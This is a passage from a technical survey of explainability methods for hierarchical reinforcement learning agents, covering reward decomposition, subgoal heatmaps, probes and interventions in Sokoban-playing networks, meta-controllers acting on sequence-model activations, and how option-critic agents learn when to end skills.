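In a second test, an agent lands a small rocket. When it fired its main engine near the landing pad, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of the rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad, which designers had added to help the agent learn. The crash penalty hardly mattered, although an observer would probably assume that the agent was trying to avoid a crash. Juozapaitis and colleagues report that the penalty generally mattered little at other decisions too. In the HRA version, they also noticed large positive values for components that can only be penalties. They traced this error, which the total alone would probably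 have hidden, to the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights.

A newer method also splits the forecast by time and event. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) has the agent learn how likely each of several events is at each future step. If every event has a fixed reward, one can recompute the expected rewards from these probabilities. Splitting values by event is mathematically a special case of reward decomposition, but the paper suggests that people find probabilities easier to interpret. For the submarine, "fighting carries a 30% risk of running out of air within 50 steps" (an invented figure) is clearer than a difference of 6 points.

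### Why a single move needs its goal

*Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* (Rietz, Magg and colleagues, *Neural Computing and Applications*, 2022) combines reward decomposition with a hierarchy modelled on h-DQN. The agent moves in 25-centimetre steps around a square arena, 12 metres on each side. It has to visit two places, one on the left and one on the right, in either order, and an obstacle makes the left one harder to reach. The meta-controller picks one of 121 grid points as a goal, and the low level moves the agent towards it. The low level's reward has two components, one for getting closer to the goal and one that penalises being near the obstacle.

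Rietz and colleagues first trained an agent without a hierarchy and put it exactly halfway between the two places. It slightly preferred to go east, and the obstacle component was very small. The agent could have been heading for the right-hand place, where the obstacle is irrelevant, or taking one step away from the obstacle before driving left. The explanation covered only one move, so it was compatible with both plans. When they changed the state to record that the agent had already visited the right-hand place, the obstacle component grew noticeably, although the agent had not moved.

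The hierarchy lets an observer see the agent's goal. The researchers compared two states that differed only in the goal the meta-controller had set. When the obstacle lay between the agent and the goal, the agent preferred south because the other moves brought larger obstacle penalties. When the goal was on the open side, the agent preferred east. The obstacle component for a step east was ten times as large in the first case as in the second, even though the step led to the same spot. The value of a move includes everything the agent expects to do afterwards, so it is hard to interpret without knowing where the agent is going.

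This explains a move by its goal, but not why the meta-controller chose that goal. The design would also allow a decomposed meta-controller, but the one in the experiment had an undivided reward, so its choice of one grid point out of 121 remains as opaque as in h-DQN.

Rietz and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in explaining choices by values. A small obstacle component may mean that the agent has learned to avoid the obstacle perfectly, or that it has not yet learned that the obstacle lowers its reward. Policies also settle before value functions do. In their training run, the low level's value estimates for six sample states kept changing drastically long after the agent had reached a success rate of almost 100%. Stopping training at different times could therefore produce equally successful agents with quite different explanations. The researchers designed the hierarchy and the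 reward components by hand, and they left a user study to future work. They cite an earlier study in which people who saw reward decomposition understood an agent significantly better than people who only watched it.

### Heatmaps over possible subgoals

If the subgoals are places, a map can show the meta-controller's values. Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019), in *Dot-to-Dot*, did this for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a table. The meta-controller sets an intermediate position for the cube, and the low level moves the arm. For one configuration, with the cube and its final target in opposite corners, they divided the tabletop into a grid and coloured each point by its value as a subgoal.

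After one round of training, the values were nearly equal everywhere, though slightly higher near the target. After full training, they covered a much wider range, and the highest values lay about halfway between the cube and the target. Beyret and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned a notion of distance that takes friction into account. One map is not enough to support this conclusion, because a preference for the middle could have other causes. A better test would have been to move the target or change the friction and check whether the highest values shifted as expected.

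The agent uses two networks at the high level. One proposes the subgoal, and the other estimates how good it is. The map shows the second network's estimates, so it does not directly show why the agent chose a subgoal. The paper states that the point with the highest value becomes the subgoal, but the first network only learns to propose points that the second rates highly, and it may miss the peak. The paper does not compare the proposed subgoals with the peaks on the map.

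A map also works only if the subgoals can be drawn on a flat surface. In a second task, a robot hand turns a cube and the subgoals are orientations. Beyret and colleagues found it harder to see whether these subgoals made sense. The problem remains open for agents that learn from recorded data. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that current methods for relabelling such data with subgoals give "limited transparency into why particular states are chosen".

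### Attention over a graph of known facts

Values measure how good the agent expects a choice to be. Some researchers instead use attention weights to find out which facts about the situation mattered. In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, Peng, Xing and colleagues (2022) did this with HEX-RL, an agent that plays text adventures such as *Zork*, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. HEX-RL's attention is hierarchical, but the agent has no meta-controller and chooses single commands. The same technique could show which facts a meta-controller attended to.

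As the agent plays, a language model answers questions such as "What am I carrying?", and the answers go into a graph of facts. The agent divides the graph into four parts, which cover object attributes, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and locations. Its network assigns attention weights to the entries in each part, and a program turns the highest-weighted entries into sentences. When the agent took a jewelled egg from a nest, the explanation was "egg is interactable".

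That explanation is true, but it hardly shows why the agent chose to take the egg, so HEX-RL produces a second kind of explanation after the game. It searches hundreds of recorded games for steps that regularly occur together, so that "open egg" becomes the reason for "take egg". It then keeps the steps that a language model trained on human games also predicts, and from these it keeps those that share an object or place with the step being explained or that matter for the score. The language model filter makes the explanations more natural, as Peng and colleagues intended, but it also favours reasons a human player would have had, whether or not they influenced the agent's choice.

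Forty people, mostly unfamiliar with the games, took part in the human evaluation. Each compared 10 pairs of explanations from a pool of 60, drawn from three games. One explanation in each pair came from the graph, and the other consisted of words from the game's text that received high attention. A majority preferred the graph version for making them confident in the agent's choice, for sounding human and for being understandable, and all three differences were statistically significant. People who preferred the other version called it intuitive but often incoherent, and some found the graph version robotic.

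In another comparison, participants rated the explanations made after the game about as highly as the step-by-step ones, but significantly higher for showing how the actions served the agent's goal. In a further test with 30 people, each of the last two filters improved the ratings.

All these ratings measure plausibility. An explanation that hides a mistake could even score well when people are asked whether it "makes you more confident that the agent made the right choice". None of the four parts of the evaluation tests whether the agent acts differently when a highlighted fact is removed. Such a test would be useful because the network adds the weighted facts to a summary of the full graph and the game's text, then chooses from the combination, so a fact with a low weight can still influence the command through the summary.

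A recent robot controller has a similar bypass. Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, insert a layer of "behavioural patterns" between the robot's sensors and its movements, so that people can read the pattern as a high-level tendency. But the network that computes the movements also receives the encoded sensor data directly, so it could learn to compute them without using the pattern. Detecting this would require intervening on the pattern.

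### Finding goals in an agent that has none

A method by Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, explains agents without a hierarchy by describing their behaviour as if they had intermediate goals. It has three steps:

1. From the policy, compute how likely the agent is to move from each state to each other state, and find the most likely path between every two states.
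2. Group states that likely paths connect.
3. In each group, pick a few states that many of the paths out of the group pass through, and prefer states that are far apart.

The researchers call the selected states strategic states. In a grid of four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doors.

Their user study tested whether participants could tell which agent an explanation described, rather than asking which explanations they liked. The researchers trained two agents on a small version of *Pac-Man*, one to eat the food and one to hunt the ghost. For each explanation, participants chose one of the agents or answered "unclear". Each person answered ten questions with strategic states and ten with rules from a decision tree that imitates the agent. The researchers received 37 responses and discarded 5 as probable duplicates. Participants identified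 the agent more often with strategic states (p = 0.01), and they found fewer than 5% of these explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the rule-based ones.

This is better evidence than a preference rating, because the answers could be right or wrong. It shows that intermediate goals help people recognise what an agent is trying to do, but not that the agent has such goals. In the four rooms, the policy was a table with an action for each position, so the doors cannot have been goals it was pursuing, only places it had to pass through. In an agent with a meta-controller, by contrast, the subgoal is an input to the low level, so an engineer can replace it and see what changes.

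### Explaining goals to a teammate

People who work alongside an agent have less time to study an explanation. *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) tested how much detail they need. Participants played a person trapped in an office building after an earthquake, while a robot explained why its route differed from the one they expected. The robot could give a general reason, such as a power cut, and add details only where necessary. One comparison method gave all the details in a helpful order, and another spread them throughout the plan.

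The researchers recruited 68 people online and used 54 responses across 10 scenarios.

| Method | Accuracy | Actions questioned (3 were actually wrong) | Explanations per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasons first | 94.4% | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Details spread over the plan | 86.6% | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| All details in order | 77.5% | 7.2 | 9.0 |

Accuracy is the share of responses that matched what the method predicted. Participants also reported the lowest mental demand with general reasons. Part of the benefit may come from hearing half as many explanations, since the study did not separate their number from their level of detail. The robot also explained differences between its model of the building and the person's. Its high-level policy decided what to explain, and no one asked for explanations of that policy's choices.

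*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations from a learned meta-controller. People cooked soup with an agent in Overcooked-AI, a standard test of teamwork. At every time step, the meta-controller picked one of twelve subtasks, such as fetching an onion or serving soup. A pilot with eight students showed that people could not follow an explanation at every step, so the system announced a subtask only at moments that mattered for coordination. The 38 participants each played four sessions, with written explanations, spoken ones or none.

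The explanations had no significant effect on performance, although there was a trend towards faster improvement. Spoken explanations significantly weakened participants' sense of a bond with the agent, while written ones did not. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a voice leads people to expect a partner, and that the agent could not meet this expectation. The participants were mostly experienced gamers, and with 38 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

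The announcements were faithful in that they named the subtask that directed the agent's moves. But "getting an onion" tells a teammate only what the agent is doing, not why. Reward decomposition would not have directly explained the choice either, because this meta-controller learned probabilities for its subtasks rather than a Q-value for each. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that it can change its subtask at the next step "without internal representations of why changes occurred or what alternatives were considered".

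## Reading a meta-controller's internal state

A meta-controller's network computes many intermediate activations before it outputs Q-values or subtask probabilities. These activations are unlabeled numbers, and researchers have two basic tools for working out what they encode. A probe estimates a quantity from the activations. An intervention here changes the activations, rather than the scene, to see whether the agent then acts differently.

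### Probes and interventions

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the submarine's meta-controller keeps track of oxygen. She runs the agent for several thousand steps, records the activations at each step and notes whether the oxygen was low. She then trains a simple classifier to predict her notes from the activations. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes one score for each possible answer k:

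score(k) = wₖ · h

Here h is the list of activations and wₖ is the list of weights the probe has learned for answer k. The probe outputs the answer with the highest score. If it is usually right on new episodes, the activations contain information about oxygen in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe has to be simple, because a large network could compute the oxygen level itself from information about the screen that remains in the activations. For the same reason, researchers often train a second probe on the agent's raw input and check that it is less accurate.

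A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. The oxygen gauge is part of the image, so traces of it may pass through every layer even if the choice of skill depends only on sharks. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, 2026) found that language models preserve information about correct continuations of a text without using it.

To test for use, one has to intervene. The simplest way is to add the probe's own weights to the activations:

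h′ = h + wₖ

If the meta-controller relies on this information, adding the weights for "oxygen low" to its internal state should make the submarine surface more often. Since any large disturbance can change behaviour, the test needs a control, such as adding a random vector of the same size.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Two groups have used both tools on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent has no meta-controller and chooses single moves. But one wrong push can make the level unsolvable, so a good player has to decide early where each box will go, which is close to choosing subgoals.

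The agent is a recurrent network called DRC. Before each move, it runs its three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer, so researchers can study what the network stores about a particular square. It has no built-in planning procedure or model of the game's rules.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never, and the training labels came from what the agent later did in 3,000 recorded episodes. On 1,000 new episodes, probes given only the 32 numbers for their square did far better than probes given the square's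 contents on the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions made from the 32 numbers usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

The researchers also held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes became better at predicting the agent's later moves even though the board stayed the same, so the network was evidently still computing its plan.

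For the interventions, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They mirrored and rotated 25 designs with routes for the player and 25 with routes for a box, which gave 200 levels of each type. At every step they added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the appropriate direction until the agent had followed that direction. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take.

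Depending on the layer, the probe's weights redirected the player's route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases and the box's route in 56.2% to 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size, used as a control, worked in 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for the box. The control matters most for the weakest result, where the probe's weights redirected the box 56.2% of the time and random vectors did so 31.5% of the time.

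### Information that a probe can read but that changes little

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, put the same type of agent through a harder test. They used difficult standard levels rather than specially designed ones, and a more exact intervention. It moves the activations just far enough for the probe's score to reach a chosen level α:

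h′ = h + max(0, α − w·h) · w / ‖w‖²

If the score is already at least α, nothing changes. For the direction probes, the scores of the competing answers are also set to zero.

The results distinguish what a probe can read from what drives the agent's moves. In the table, F1 measures the quality of a probe's predictions by combining the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positive cases it finds.

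| What the probe predicts | F1 | Interventions that worked, average | Interventions that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Because some pushes would make the level unsolvable, the researchers also computed a best-case result for boxes. They tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the agent followed any of them without getting a box permanently stuck.

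The probe predicted more than 90% of the agent's box moves 50 steps before they happened, and editing the plan it read often changed the push. The probe also read "next box", the quantity closest to a subgoal, fairly well, but editing it changed the agent's action as intended in only about one case in eighteen. An on-screen message such as "now going for box 3" would often have been a correct forecast, even though the information behind it had little measurable influence on the moves.

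A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, so low numbers like these do not prove that the network ignores the information. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that their edits were too narrow, because they changed the memory for one square while the other squares still held the old plan. When they stopped pushing the agent towards a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

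The two studies also report very different success rates for interventions on the player's own route, but the rates come from different tests. Bush and colleagues succeeded over 90% of the time when they offered the agent two similar routes, edited several squares and repeated the edits throughout the episode. Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded 7.1% of the time when they tested single steps of hard levels, where many alternatives are bad moves. Neither rate measures how easily the agent can be steered in general.

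Reading the plan also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. At the start of a loop, the box plan was less accurate than at comparable moments elsewhere (F1 of 51 against 68), and during the loop it improved faster (0.96 points per step against 0.60). When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. They conclude that most loops give the network time to finish its plan. The forced wait is stronger evidence for this than the probe readings alone, because it removed the supposed cause of the loops.

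### Whether the agent compared alternatives

People who ask why an agent chose one route usually expect to hear why it rejected the other, which assumes that the agent considered both. Bush and colleagues see signs that their Sokoban-playing agent does consider alternatives. The paths decoded from its network grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and the network abandons a path that turns out to be blocked. The researchers compare this process to a parallel search from both ends, in which the agent evaluates its plans.

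Taufeeque and colleagues also saw the agent revise plans, but they found no sign that it held competing plans at the same time, and no stored value it could have used to compare them. They conclude, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and pick the best. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced part of the mechanism. Certain memory channels store the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square. Learned connections extend these entries step by step from the boxes and from the goals, and obstacles receive negative values. Such a mechanism could drop a blocked route without scoring two complete plans against each other.

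A natural-sounding explanation such as "It went left because it rated the left route higher" would be unfaithful if the network never rated the two routes, even if a probe confirmed that the agent planned to go left.

### Drawing a small memory as a graph

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023), in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, avoid the guesswork by giving the agent a memory so small that one can list its contents. At each step, the memory is in one of a few numbered states. One part of the network picks the next memory state y from the previous observation and memory state, and another picks the action a from the current observation o and memory state:

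probability of aₜ and yₜ = π(aₜ | oₜ, yₜ) · ξ(yₜ | oₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

Once the agent has learned its task, one can draw its memory in three steps:

1. Run the agent many times and record its observations, memory states and actions.
2. Calculate how often each pair of observation and memory state leads to each other pair.
3. Discard the pairs that the agent never reaches and draw the others as points joined by arrows, with the action written at each point.

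In one test task, a reward is at the left or right end of a forked path, and the wrong end brings a penalty. The agent can see which end has the reward only from its starting tile. The graph, drawn from 10,000 runs, showed that the agent used its two memory states to store the side with the reward until it reached the fork. The graph also showed that the agent wasted a step at the start whenever the reward was on the right.

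In the other task, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent can listen for it for a small penalty, but what it hears is wrong 15% of the time. The graph shows that the agent with ten memory states learned to listen until it heard the tiger behind the same door at least twice in a row, and then to open the other door.

There is good reason to think these graphs are faithful, because the action depends only on the current observation and the memory state, so no hidden path can influence it. The graphs cover only situations that came up in the recorded runs, and people still have to work out what each state means. The main limit is size. Nishimori and colleagues restrict the method to fairly simple tasks and expect continuous or high-dimensional memories to be hard to interpret. The same steps would work for a meta-controller that has a small discrete memory and chooses skills instead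 of single actions, but the Sokoban player's memory consists of thousands of continuous values.

### A meta-controller inside a sequence model

The studies so far examined agents without a hierarchy. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google looked for subgoals inside a sequence model and then built a meta-controller that acts on the model's activations. A sequence model predicts what comes next in a series, as a language model does with text. This one learned to predict the next action in recordings of agents that visit coloured cells in a set order. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the agents' goals.

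The team used two small worlds. In one, an agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has to walk between four coloured cells by controlling its eight joints.

In the grid world, the team trained linear probes to read the current subgoal from each layer of the model. There were four subgoals, each consisting of two colours to visit in order, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Probe accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and jumped to about 50% around the middle. Some of the errors are unavoidable, because an agent heading for red may make the same first moves as one heading for green. As an agent's moves revealed more about where it was going, the probe put more probability on the correct subgoal.

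At this stage the model was only following recordings, so the probe read its guess about another agent's goal. To find out whether they could make the model pursue a subgoal itself, the team trained one linear controller for each subgoal. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer:

e ← e + U e

The base model's weights stayed fixed. The researchers then switched the controllers on by hand in the correct order. The model had a high success rate on sequences that were longer than those in training and combined the subgoals in new ways. Control worked best near the middle of the model, whereas the probes could read the subgoal from the middle to the end. Kobayashi and colleagues find this intuitive, since the later layers have to turn a subgoal into individual moves.

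This intervention differs from the ones in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights, so they tested the quantity the probe read. Kobayashi and colleagues trained their controllers separately to produce the right behaviour. The controllers' success shows that intervening on the middle layers can steer the model, but not that the quantity the probe reads normally controls the model's behaviour.

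### A gate that holds or replaces the subgoal

So far the researchers had told the controllers which subgoal was active. They then removed the labels and trained a meta-controller to find the subgoals by itself. It has the following parts:

- The encoder proposes a new controller code at every step. The code is a list of eight numbers, which the encoder draws at random from a normal distribution. It computes the mean and spread of this distribution from the model's activations and from a summary of the whole episode, including what happens later.
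- The switching unit computes a gate value β between 0 and 1. It uses the current activations, a memory of earlier ones and the previous code, but no information about the future.
- The decoder turns the resulting code z into a matrix U, which changes the base model's activations as before.

The gate determines how much of the new code replaces the old one:

zₜ = βₜ × new code + (1 − βₜ) × old code

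If one of the eight numbers is −1 in the old code and 1 in the new one, a β of 0.02 gives 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96, so the old code stays almost intact and the model continues towards the same subgoal. A β of 0.98 gives 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96, so the new code replaces the old one almost completely. Even with β at 0.02, though, only about 36% of the original code would remain after 50 steps, because the small changes accumulate. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the team therefore used a threshold that makes the gate either fully open or fully closed.

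The meta-controller learned from recordings by minimising the sum, over all steps, of

−ln p(aₜ) + α × D(proposed codes, standard normal distribution)

The first term is small when the steered model gives a high probability to aₜ, the action the recorded agent took. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes is from a standard normal distribution. A larger α penalizes the codes more heavily for carrying information about the episode.

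Neither term directly rewards the gate for opening rarely or at particular moments. But after training, the gate's value was almost always close to 0 or 1, and the gate opened when the recorded agent moved on to its next subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the match "essentially perfect". As evidence, they show example episodes from both worlds and report checking the switching patterns by hand, but they give no error rate. The match appeared only within a range of α values.

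Freezing the base model was essential. Training it together with the meta-controller usually caused the gate to open once at the very beginning and then stay closed. Such a system can still predict actions, but its gate does not show when the subgoal changes. Including a gate in the equations therefore does not guarantee that it will be readable after training.

### One reward at the end of a long task

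The team then used the meta-controller for reinforcement learning on new tasks that were longer than those in the recordings. In the grid world, the agent had to visit twelve cells in the correct order and received a single reward only if it completed the whole sequence. Choosing one action at a time, the pretrained model would succeed about once in a million attempts.

The encoder cannot be used at this stage because it requires future activations as input. A new policy replaced it, which received only past and present activations and learned to choose codes. The base model, the switching unit and the decoder stayed the same. The new policy picks a code when the gate opens, and the model acts under that code until the gate opens again and the policy picks another.

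Across 30 runs, with three meta-controllers for each of ten pretrained models, only this full method learned the tasks. The four alternatives that failed to learn them within a million episodes were ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions, an earlier hierarchical method called CompILE, a meta-controller trained jointly with the base model, and one whose gate was open at every step. The last started with a fairly high success rate but did not improve. Holding a code over many steps apparently helped the agent learn which choices had led to the reward.

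These results come from favourable conditions. The worlds are small, and the researchers built the tasks from known subgoals, so they could check the gate against the correct answer. In most real recordings, nobody knows where one subgoal ends and the next begins. Training also required clean recordings, because the meta-controller compressed subgoals into codes less well when the recorded agents behaved more erratically. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because their setting was controlled.

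### Whether the codes keep their meaning

The researchers examined the part that chose the subgoals before reinforcement learning, but a different part chooses them afterward. Explaining the final agent by reading its codes therefore requires checking whether a code that meant "go to blue" before reinforcement learning still means that.

The labels may still apply during reinforcement learning, because the frozen decoder always produces the same matrix U from the same code. But the new policy may choose codes that nobody has labelled. During the first stage, the term with α kept the codes near a standard normal distribution. The reinforcement learning objective has no such term and depends only on whether the agent completes the task. An unusual code might combine two subgoals or exploit a quirk in the base model. It could also affect when later switches happen, because the switching unit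 receives the previous code as an input.

Even before this stage, the labels were only loosely accurate. To test them, Kobayashi and colleagues let the ant walk under randomly drawn codes and collected those that were active when it reached a particular colour. They then imposed these codes in other layouts and at other moments. With a "go to blue" code imposed at step 30, the ant reached its goal in 36% of attempts, up from 23% without it. In another test, the ant had to go directly from one colour to another, a transition that never occurred in its training. The matching code raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

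The codes therefore influence where the ant goes, even in unfamiliar situations, but in most attempts the ant did not reach the intended colour. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the codes came from noisy sampling in different layouts. Still, "go to blue" describes a tendency, and the test does not support presenting it as the agent's subgoal.

Repeating this test with codes chosen by the trained policy would show whether the labels still hold, but the paper reports no such test. Even if they did, they would identify the subgoal but not explain why the policy chose it, because the policy is another recurrent network that nobody has probed. Similarly, the gate shows when a switch happened, but not whether switching was worth more than continuing.

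### Larger models

Kobayashi and colleagues hope that their approach will help people to interpret and control large language models. They compare it with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that learns to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of active features, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. A sparse autoencoder encodes activations one moment at a time, while the meta-controller keeps a code over many steps and learns by changing what the model does. They therefore expect the meta-controller to be better suited to control, and possibly able to find interpretable interventions that last for a while. They did not compare the two methods experimentally, and they leave language models to future work.

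Searches up to October 2026 found no study that repeats the method on a larger model. The nearest work uses other techniques to ask related questions about language models. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) examines a model that can emit a special marker and then continue its reasoning in hidden activations instead of words. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the marker would come next, and used an intervention to test whether the hidden step contributes to the answer. They conclude that the marker reflects a learned policy for switching and is more than a habit of style. They also compared the model before and after reinforcement learning and found that it switched about half as often afterward. The codes of Kobayashi and colleagues still need a comparison of this kind.

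## Explaining the decision to keep or replace the current skill

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method, older than the gate of Kobayashi and colleagues, that trains an agent to decide when to switch skills based on the value of switching. The agent learns which actions to take within each skill, which skill to choose, and when to end each skill from the task's reward. People set only the number of skills.

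### How an agent learns when to stop

The option-critic agent learns each skill's termination condition as a function β(s, g), the probability that skill g ends in state s. To train β, it compares the value of continuing with the value of letting the meta-controller choose again:

A(s, g) = Q(s, g) − V(s)

A is the advantage of the current skill. V(s) is the average of the skills' values, weighted by how likely the meta-controller is to pick each one. After every move, a learning step adjusts the weights w that produce β:

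w ← w − α × (slope of β with respect to w) × A(s, g)

Because of the minus sign, a negative advantage raises the probability of ending the skill and a positive one lowers it. Suppose the submarine is rescuing divers and, using invented numbers, continuing is worth 4.0 and the average over skills is 4.3. The advantage is −0.3, so learning makes the rescue more likely to end in this state because choosing again is worth 0.3 more than continuing.

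That sentence explains a change to β during training, not the cause of any single switch. If β is 0.5 and the learning step α is 0.25, one update moves β only to about 0.505. Whether the skill then ends depends on a random draw against β, which thousands of earlier updates have shaped. When the agent acts, it computes β directly from the state without looking up the advantage, so β may not match the current advantage. Bacon and colleagues let the values learn faster than the ending rule, so β may still reflect an older comparison. By contrast, Sutton and colleagues' agent compares the two values at every step and uses the result to decide whether to switch.

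The agent can still learn to end its skills at points that look sensible. In a grid of four rooms, skills were more likely to end near the doorways, although nobody had told the agent about doorways. In Seaquest, an agent with two skills used one for moving up and the other for moving down. These patterns make the switches easy to describe, but Bacon and colleagues did not test why the agent ended its skills at those points.

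### Charging for a switch

Bacon and colleagues also found that skills get shorter as training goes on. Single moves are enough to solve any task, so the reward doesn't favour keeping a skill. To counter this, they added a margin of 0.01 to the advantage in their Atari experiments.

*When Waiting is not an Option* gives such a margin a meaning. Choosing a skill takes computation, while following one is cheap, so the agent pays a deliberation cost η (eta) each time a skill ends. In the learning step, A + η replaces A, and learning pushes towards ending only if

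A(s, g) + η < 0

With a cost of 0.5, the submarine's sum is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so learning now pushes towards keeping the rescue skill. The reason is still readable, since choosing again was worth only 0.3 more, which is less than the cost. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes the cost in the same way, as the margin by which another skill must beat the current one to replace it. The example follows the simpler of two versions, in which the values count only the game's rewards. In the other, they also include future deliberation costs, so the 4.0 and the 4.3 would change.

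In the Atari game Amidar, the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Without a cost for switching skills, the agent came to end its skill at every step, whereas with the cost it kept each skill for long stretches and ended it only at certain intersections, where it had to choose a direction.

A person chooses the switching cost, and its effect depends on the size of the agent's value estimates. A cost of 0.5 decides the invented case, but it would have changed nothing in the Seaquest scene, where Emunds and colleagues' agent rated fighting 4.68 points above rescuing. The best setting also varied from game to game. In Hero, the agent in the simpler version scored 2,625 points without a cost and 20,100 with a cost of 0.02, while a cost of 0.005 in the other version reduced the score to zero. A full answer to "why did it keep the skill?" therefore includes that an engineer chose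 the switching cost and, ideally, why they chose that value.

### Skills that end at every step

Liu and Jing (2026) show mathematically in *When Do Options Help?* why training drifts towards constantly ending skills when there is no penalty for ending them. Common implementations set V(s) to the value of the best skill instead of the average. The current skill's value can then at most equal V(s), so its advantage is never positive and learning can only raise β. They prove that if the ending rule and the meta-controller use the same values, training moves towards a rule that ends the skill at every step. Since the current skill is never worth more than the best one, pointing this out can't explain why a switch happened at a particular step and not twenty steps earlier.

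To test what learned endings contribute, Liu and Jing trained a second agent that had to end its skill after every move. In a version of the four-room grid where every move costs a point, agents with learned endings reached the goal in about 963 steps with one skill and 117 with eight, compared with 963 and 122 for agents with forced endings, a difference within the margin of error. With the original reward, agents with learned endings needed 12% to 24% fewer steps when they had two skills, but 11% to 37% more when they had eight. In neural versions, neither kind of agent was consistently faster. Liu and Jing call the deliberation cost a stopgap, but they leave open whether their analysis applies to agents trained with one.

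They also found, unexpectedly, that extra skills helped because different skills failed in different states. In one setting, a typical skill had settled on a wrong move in about 59% of states, however many skills there were, but the share of states in which all of them failed fell from 59% with one skill to 4% with eight. In such an agent, a switch may just replace a skill that fails in the current state with one that works there. An explanation that cites the new skill's higher value could be faithful and still lead a reader to think the switch was part of a strategy, when it only worked around a faulty skill.

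### One skill that takes over

Too much pressure to continue causes the opposite failure. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) compares several penalties for ending a skill in the four-room grid. One method, from 2025, sets a larger penalty when the skill has run for less time. The table gives averages per episode over ten training runs.

| Cost of ending a skill | Steps to the goal | Endings | Switches to another skill | Steps per skill |
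|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Based on duration | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Based on values | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The duration-based cost produced long skills and by far the longest routes. Ammoura and colleagues warn that under such a cost, one skill can dominate even where switching would be better. The agent's plan looks clear and steady to an observer because the cost penalizes ending a skill early, so the steadiness is little evidence that the plan is good.

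The table also shows that, without a penalty, the meta-controller picked the same skill again after more than half of all endings. Describing each ending as a change of plan would therefore be wrong most of the time.

The method in the last row is their own. It sets the cost by comparing the current skill with its best rival:

cost(s, g) = the larger of 0 and Q(s, g) − (highest value among the other skills)

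In the submarine example, the average of 4.3 means that at least one other skill is worth more than the rescue skill's 4.0, so the cost is zero. The advantage stays at −0.3, and learning pushes towards ending the rescue, whereas the fixed cost of 0.5 favoured continuing it. If rescuing were worth 4.6 and the best alternative 4.2, the cost would be 0.4. The agent learns to predict this cost in a separate training task because, if it could set the cost to maximise its return, it would choose zero.

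This gives a better reason than a fixed cost does, because it identifies the competing skill and the gap between it and the current one. It also seems to help when the task changes. In a game where a ball has to reach a target, the researchers moved the target after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, their agent reached it 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based one. The results varied widely between runs (the standard deviations were 27 to 38 points), so the size of the gain is uncertain. The reason also depends on the accuracy of the value estimates, and Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted cost may reflect outdated values for a while after a change.

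### A learned schedule against a fixed clock

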